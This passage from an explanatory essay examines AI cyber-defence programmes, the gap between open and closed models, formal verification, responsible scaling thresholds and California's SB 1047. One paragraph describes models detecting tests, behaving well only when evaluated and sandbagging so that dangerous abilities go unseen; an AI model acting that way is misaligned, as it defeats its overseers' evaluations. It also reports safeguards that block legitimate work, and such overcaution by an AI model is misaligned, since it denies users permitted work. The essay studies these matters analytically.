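| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported findings that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

Critics have focused on the top and bottom rows. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), calls the result "a staggering failure".

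The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers can't fix findings that nobody has reported to them. They had patched about 12% of those that Anthropic reported. Cornelißen points out that the ledger's "fixed" label misses many of these patches, and that the dashboard leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Still, 12% after seven months is low, and no better than the 14% of serious vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched by May.

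AI searches for software vulnerabilities are limited by how many findings people can check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company is limited by its "human capacity to validate these findings". The service shifts that work to maintainers, who can request scans and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search, checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 vulnerabilities he has reported.

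### Whether the head start was long enough

A defender's head start ends when attackers can get a similar model that they control. This will most likely be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it after release.

In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared it with closed models on an Epoch AI index that combines several cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, while Mythos Preview reached 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

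A later comparison had a similar result. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi, whose developer published the weights in November, did about as well in simulated attacks on computer networks as a Mythos model from June, a gap of about five months. General ability spreads faster. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi only 93 days behind the best closed models overall.

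So defenders had roughly six months. That is enough time to patch a single serious vulnerability, which Anthropic says takes maintainers two weeks on average, but far too little to patch all the reported ones. Between April 7, when Glasswing began, and November 2, maintainers patched about three reported findings a day. At that rate they would need another four years to deal with the 4,458 that remained, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or duplicates, but tens of thousands of other findings had not yet been checked.

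A patch must also reach users. When programmers publish a fix in open-source code, anyone can study it to find the flaw and attack people who haven't updated yet. This used to take an expert a lot of time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the task to GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The tests took place offline, and the same approach failed against Google's Chrome, but the results show that a published fix can help attackers if users get it late.

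The head start was therefore long enough for organizations that own their code, employ security staff and can quickly update their users' software, but too short for volunteers who maintain widely used code.

It may not have been needed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. A run of serious vulnerabilities followed, which commentators called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

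His evidence can't show what would have happened in April, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had already been working for months. Garrity's observation that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic is hard to interpret for the same reason. It may mean the vulnerabilities were never very useful to attackers, but a successful head start for defenders would also result in few attacks.

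### Proving that software has no flaws

However many vulnerabilities programmers patch, a better AI model may find another. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program can't fail in a particular way, whatever input it receives. A computer then checks every step of the proof. Experts once needed years to verify a single program, so hardly anyone did it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports bugs that had gone undetected for years. The process began with existing tests that feed random data into a program to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, software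 converted each test into a mathematical statement, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, and attackers have long used such errors to take control of computers. When a proof failed because of a bug in the program, Claude could fix the bug and try again.

The proofs cover only the properties that someone wrote down, so a library that never makes a memory error may still accept a forged password. The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, which few laptops or phones use. But within those limits, a far better model doesn't help an attacker, because there are no errors to find. If programmers use a six-month lead to write proofs, those proofs can therefore keep protecting people after the lead ends.

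### Telling defence from attack

Nielsen admires Buterin's essay but thinks classifying technologies as defensive or offensive will be very tricky, because most have more than one use. Many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. A country can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but nobody would conclude from this that vaccines are offensive.

Mythos illustrates his point. It finds vulnerabilities, but it was also the strongest model on two tests of how well models build attacks. Anthropic made it defensive by choosing who could use it. Restricting access works for a while, but it conflicts with the other meaning of the "d", because a single company decided which 50 organizations would get protection first. Smaller companies have good reason to object. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it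 merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers.

Other cases are easier to classify. Air filters are hard to use in an attack, as are proofs that a software library has no memory errors. A funder can start with these and leave the arguable cases for later.

The problem is worse for general AI, because a developer who trains a more capable model usually improves attack and defence together. The developer can give defenders early access to each new model, but they then have new vulnerabilities to fix before they have finished with the last ones. Defensive acceleration can change who benefits first from a more capable model, but it can't by itself slow the arrival of the next one, which is why Buterin ended up discussing ways to slow AI development.

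Nielsen mainly worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if none exist, but if some do, there may be no defence to accelerate, and the only protection is that nobody learns the recipe. He doesn't think this would mean giving up on progress, because he counts decisions to abandon or restrict harmful technologies as progress. People have made such decisions about asbestos, lead additives and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, in some cases against the interests of very profitable industries.

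### Who pays for defence

Protective technologies need a programme to speed them up because they are less profitable than dangerous ones. A company that makes the internet safer can't charge everyone who benefits, so it invests too little. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit, since more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. He complains that Buterin doesn't explain how markets should change.

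Buterin later offered a partial answer, a scheme he calls deep funding. Donors often don't know about the open-source projects that everyone relies on, so when people vote on where money should go, popular apps get most of it. In deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, but they answer only a small random sample of these questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that predicts the remaining answers, and the scheme combines the models whose predictions best match the jurors' answers. Money can then pass from a well-known program to the obscure code it depends on.

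According to Anthropic, programmers paid to fix their own companies' code used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months using Glasswing's reports. Paying more maintainers to check reports and write patches would protect far more people in the same six months, without slowing AI down.

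AI could eventually do more of this work, but it is better at some parts than others. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether two frontier models from 2026 could patch six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely succeeded. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The researchers work for the security company 1Password, and six deliberately difficult cases are weak evidence about ordinary bugs. But the results suggest that repair is a good target for defensive research, since AI has improved much faster at finding vulnerabilities than at repairing them.

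### What accelerationists accept and reject

Accelerationists mostly accept building defences but object to holding anything back. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, Andreessen himself proposed using AI for cyber and biological defence. By the reasoning of Andreessen's manifesto, each month that Anthropic withheld Mythos also deprived people of whatever scientists or doctors might have done with it.

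That drawback was real but limited. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone. According to the company's announcement, it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The public therefore waited at most seven months for a model of this class.

The founders of e/acc believe that markets find useful things by trying many at once, so they could object more generally that someone has to decide which technologies count as protective, and that Buterin or a government may judge no better than the regulators the founders distrust. This is a good reason to spread money across many defences. But the objection is weaker against subsidies than against bans, because a funder who backs the wrong air filter wastes some money, while a regulator who bans the wrong technology may stop anyone from discovering the mistake. It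 is strongest against the hardware pause, where a wrong decision would stop nearly all large-scale AI computing at once.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some of the most influential safety research has made AI more useful, and so more profitable to develop. This gives safety advocates their own reason to doubt that protective and dangerous technologies can be separated.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, which they developed partly because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an AI system. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred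 answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, even though the original was more than 100 times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among AI companies.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, argued in 2023 that it had still done more good than harm. He thought companies would soon have found some other way to make their models useful, and that safety researchers needed to get past this simple technique to study harder problems. Nobody can test what would have happened without the research, but he conceded that it had some accelerating effect.

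In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues looked for the same overlap in the tests that safety researchers use. They condensed many models' scores on tests of general ability into one number per model, then calculated how strongly scores on safety tests correlated with that number. For many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, the correlation was strong. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score, and claim progress on safety without having done any safety research.

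Other scores didn't improve with general ability. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Accelerationists sometimes suggest that better AI will be safer, and the paper's results support this for truthfulness but not for weapons. The researchers recommended that safety work concentrate on problems that general progress won't solve.

Later work shows that such research is possible. In 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with dangerous weapons. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the chatbot, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They did not give the chatbot new abilities, and they increased the computation needed to run it by about 24%.

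Even this kind of research can speed up AI in another way. In May 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos because the company lacked strong enough safeguards, and it planned to release models of that class once it had them. Better safeguards bring that release forward, and the revenue can pay for training the next model. Accelerationists should welcome this, but safety advocates who think frontier AI is already advancing too fast have to count it as a drawback.

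## Company rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities

When Anthropic withheld Mythos for lack of safeguards, it followed an approach that AI companies had been writing into their policies since 2023. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model crosses a capability threshold, it will put particular safeguards in place before continuing training or release. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might need filters that block such help and security good enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing the model. Models without that capability need only ordinary precautions, and a company that builds the safeguards in time doesn't have to pause training or release.

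Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to address risks that didn't exist yet but could emerge rapidly. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), much as the NIH guidelines had graded laboratories from P1 to P4. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet say what such models would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

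OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks over the next eight months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models with enough access and skill to sabotage their own developers, and one concerns models that automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI (2026), it was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels".

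The companies disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to include. In April 2025 OpenAI moved political manipulation out of its framework and into its terms of service, as Fortune (2025) reported. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### One threshold from start to finish

In February 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its biological weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with a basic scientific education. But the model had improved at tasks related to making weapons, so the company decided to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed a need for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the May release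 of that model, Claude Opus 4.

The most direct test was a small trial, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, according to *Primers • Claude 4*. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit for acceptable risk, which equals a score of 70% when the first group scores 25%. Each group's result had a spread of 13 points either way, and a trial of this size couldn't show whether the model exceeded the limit.

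The other evidence was mixed too. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. The Stack reported that they saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor.

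Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it never confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The new safeguards were narrow. Constitutional classifiers blocked detailed help with biological weapons, but not single facts anyone can look up. Anthropic paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get past all the protections, and hired firms to look for them on black markets. Vetted scientists could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. At ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy a terabyte, which gives the security team time to notice.

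Anthropic reported no delay to the release. It had been preparing the safeguards since February and switched them on at launch. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, but its 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve them. This looks like the regulatory ratchet, except that the models had improved so much by then that Anthropic could no longer argue the risk was low.

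Two details count against Anthropic. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it reached ASL-3 without a public definition, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. And about a week before the launch, it amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main biological danger came from jailbreaks. That may be right, but Anthropic will have trouble persuading outsiders because it loosened the requirement so soon before it had to meet it.

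The safeguards also did not always work as promised. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### When tests can't settle the question

Anthropic was not sure whether Opus 4 had capabilities dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards, but it could act as if the model did because the safeguards were not very burdensome. The same uncertainty matters much more when safeguards would make a company fall behind its competitors.

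Anthropic says the biological risk from its models falls in a "zone of ambiguity". The models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be little help to someone trying to grow one, so the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Having people do the work in a real laboratory is a better test, but Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

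Anthropic's early policy tried to allow for uncertainty by requiring tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and the next threshold. In the first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure, because nobody could measure the distance to a threshold that precisely, and lengthened the testing interval to six months.

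The 2026 policy mostly replaces fixed tests and lists of safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely. This is more sensible than relying on a test that every new model passes. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

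Testers also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. A test can look artificial if, for instance, it offers a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. A model that notices might behave well only during the test, or it might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is especially damaging to an if-then commitment, because the safeguards are never triggered if testers never see the dangerous ability. Anthropic expects the problem to grow once models do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and argues that reviewers should then carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

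### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic withdrew this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For the last, it cited a report from the research organization RAND on protecting models from the world's most capable state hackers. RAND considered such security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had made that level of security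 a condition for its next model, it would have promised to stop until the problem was solved.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that automate research, it recommends that every developer be able to show that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are more modest and include ambitious security research and detailed logs of AI development. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations:

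- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before going on.

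Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is close to the accelerationist argument that rivals won't stop. The argument is serious, but a company in a close race can make it at almost any time, so a promise with this exception restrains the company least when competition is fiercest. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

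### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

Anthropic's automated-research threshold concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally get a threefold gain from more compute and another threefold gain from better methods each year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9 in a normal year and 81 in a year at double the rate.

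Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

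On November 10, Anthropic announced in an investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on forecasts of future models rather than observations of current ones. Zinner notes that relying on forecasts allows the company to act before it has evidence, since a benchmark can reveal faster research only after the research is done. But Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

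Crossing the threshold didn't by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan calls for security research, AI systems that search its development logs for suspicious behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already completed one part, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October, about three months ahead of target.

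OpenAI's threshold had more immediate effects. On August 7 the company announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had also had a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also isolated risky programs from the internet and extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

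OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

### How much the thresholds have delayed

| Case | Reason | What the company held back | How long |
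|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out its biological threshold | Detailed help with biological weapons | No reported delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release | At most seven months, until the public had a model of this class |
| OpenAI models in training, summer 2026 | Hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
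| OpenAI's largest planned run, summer 2026 | The same | The whole run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Critical" hacking ability | Its most powerful hacking tools, for most users | General release 27 days after the first warning |

The 27 days aren't a measured delay, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date. Mythos is also an awkward example, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking and the company withheld the model voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30. Its chief executive still rejects a pause in AI development.

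Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing more capable models between May 2025 and early November 2026, and the only training pause with a known length lasted two weeks. Critics who call thresholds a disguised pause are therefore wrong about what happened, but they have a point about the early policies. Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, and nobody knew how to build the safeguards for its highest levels.

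Most of the burden on other people came from safeguards that blocked legitimate uses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a description of its safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Repeated interruptions are a real restriction for a scientist, but they are far from technological stasis.

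The opposite criticism, that companies loosen their thresholds whenever the thresholds would constrain them, fits the record better but not completely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a version of it, arguing that the 2025 framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back at the higher levels before having to keep it. On the other hand, Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it could have waited for clearer evidence, and OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. The companies have accepted safeguards that cost them money, lost them some customers or delayed them by a few weeks, but they have not kept an unconditional promise to stop until safeguards were ready while a rival carried on.

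Companies can also change their own terms. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law, so a company there can no longer simply abandon its framework, though it still writes most of the thresholds.

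## California's SB 1047

In February 2024, five months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have turned such company promises into legal duties. Many opponents treated the bill as an attack on technology itself. The newsletter From the New World claimed that it "would intentionally destroy the startup and open source AI ecosystems".

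The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final version in late August by 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate then approved it by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Congress had never passed a bill like it (Kohler and Klaus 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill on September 29.

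Wiener amended the bill heavily, and several of the best-known criticisms concern wording he removed before the final votes. The version that reached the governor was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied to "covered models", which included any newly trained model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had taken about a tenth as many operations to train.

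Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10^18, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and the model meets both conditions. If the price falls below $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million and the bill no longer applies. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more models of this size.

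The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model became a "developer" under the bill only if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the same prices, that much fine-tuning costs about $42 million.

| Invented firm | What it does | Cost of the computing | Does the bill apply? |
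|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that has raised $150 million | Trains its own model with 2 × 10^25 operations | About $28 million | No |
| A large laboratory | Trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | About $417 million | Yes |
| A firm adapting an open model | Fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 operations | About $3 million | No, even if the original is a covered model |

The $150 million the start-up raised from investors makes no difference, because the bill's coverage depended on what a developer spent on computing for one model.

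From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to revise both compute thresholds every year as evidence came in. It could not change the dollar thresholds, which could rise only with inflation unless the legislature changed them. The agency therefore couldn't have extended the law to companies that trained models for less than those amounts.

### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including any that someone might add later, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

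Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything except training and testing it or complying with the law. A company therefore couldn't have avoided the rule by keeping a dangerous model for its own research.

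Critical harm covered four kinds of event:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- A cyberattack on critical infrastructure causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.
- A model acting with little human oversight does equally severe harm, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.
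- Some other grave harm to public safety occurs on a comparable scale.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It did not cover biased hiring software or deepfakes of politicians.

The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. The bill barred employers from punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote lengthy letters about the bill, but The Markup (2024) noted that they said little about this protection.

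The attorney general would have enforced the law by suing. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. For the $139 million model, the maximum penalties would have been about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

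The law would have affected outsiders mainly through its rules for cloud computing. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, record how the customer paid, and be able to cut the customer off. This would have been surveillance, but only of customers spending about $100 million.

Like the 737 MAX grounding, SB 1047 named specific risks and covered few companies. It had no expiry date, but its ban on release applied to individual models, and a developer could lift the ban by reducing the model's risk.

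### What Wiener removed

The committee's amendments in June removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have freed a developer from most of the bill if it could certify, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. This was a sound objection, and the committee agreed with it. But the Chamber exaggerated when it said the certification requirement would stop companies from training frontier models, because a company without the exemption could still train under the bill's safety rules.

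A larger set of changes followed on August 15. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. (Dan Hendrycks, who leads the associated Center for AI Safety, later came to support a pause.)

| Subject | Before August 15 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
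| False statements | Penalty of perjury for a false certificate | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties on developers for safety violations | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | More than $10 million |
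| Testing | Specify the tests before training | Record the tests before release |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for covered models and large clusters | No rule on prices |

The June text also required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. If a state agency accredits the auditors, this requirement is close to a licence, although the committee denied in the same document that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The final text required the audit but not the certificate.

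The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to obey the law, even before any harm had occurred. Calvin thought this power was narrow because California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main objection was to the new agency's power to prescribe safety practices and punish companies before any harm occurred. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted. It now believed the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. It still worried about early court orders, unclear rules for auditors and the short deadline for reporting incidents.

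Anthropic also thought opposition had grown so large because, "until very late in the process", the bill's supporters had underrated the risk that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the field of catastrophic risk, which was young and full of disagreement. The limited duty exemption and the perjury clause are good examples of this problem, since neither did much to prevent a catastrophe and both were easy for opponents to attack.

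### Open-weight models

Critics' most alarming claim was that SB 1047 would end the release of open-weight models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die" (The Nation, 2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would stifle open source and hamstring academic research. An *Open Letter* with 228 signatories, headed by Ion Stoica of Berkeley, asked for a veto on similar grounds.

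Opponents first objected to the bill's shutdown requirement. They argued that because a developer can't shut down copies of a model it has published, the requirement would in effect have banned publishing any covered model.

According to Wiener's July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he had never intended the shutdown duty to cover copies outside a developer's control. But the June definition limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" only for modified versions, not for the original model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out this flaw on August 2. The final text applied the limit to both, so the shutdown objection fails against it. Marcus also told Li in a public reply that the duty didn't cover models that had left their developer's control.

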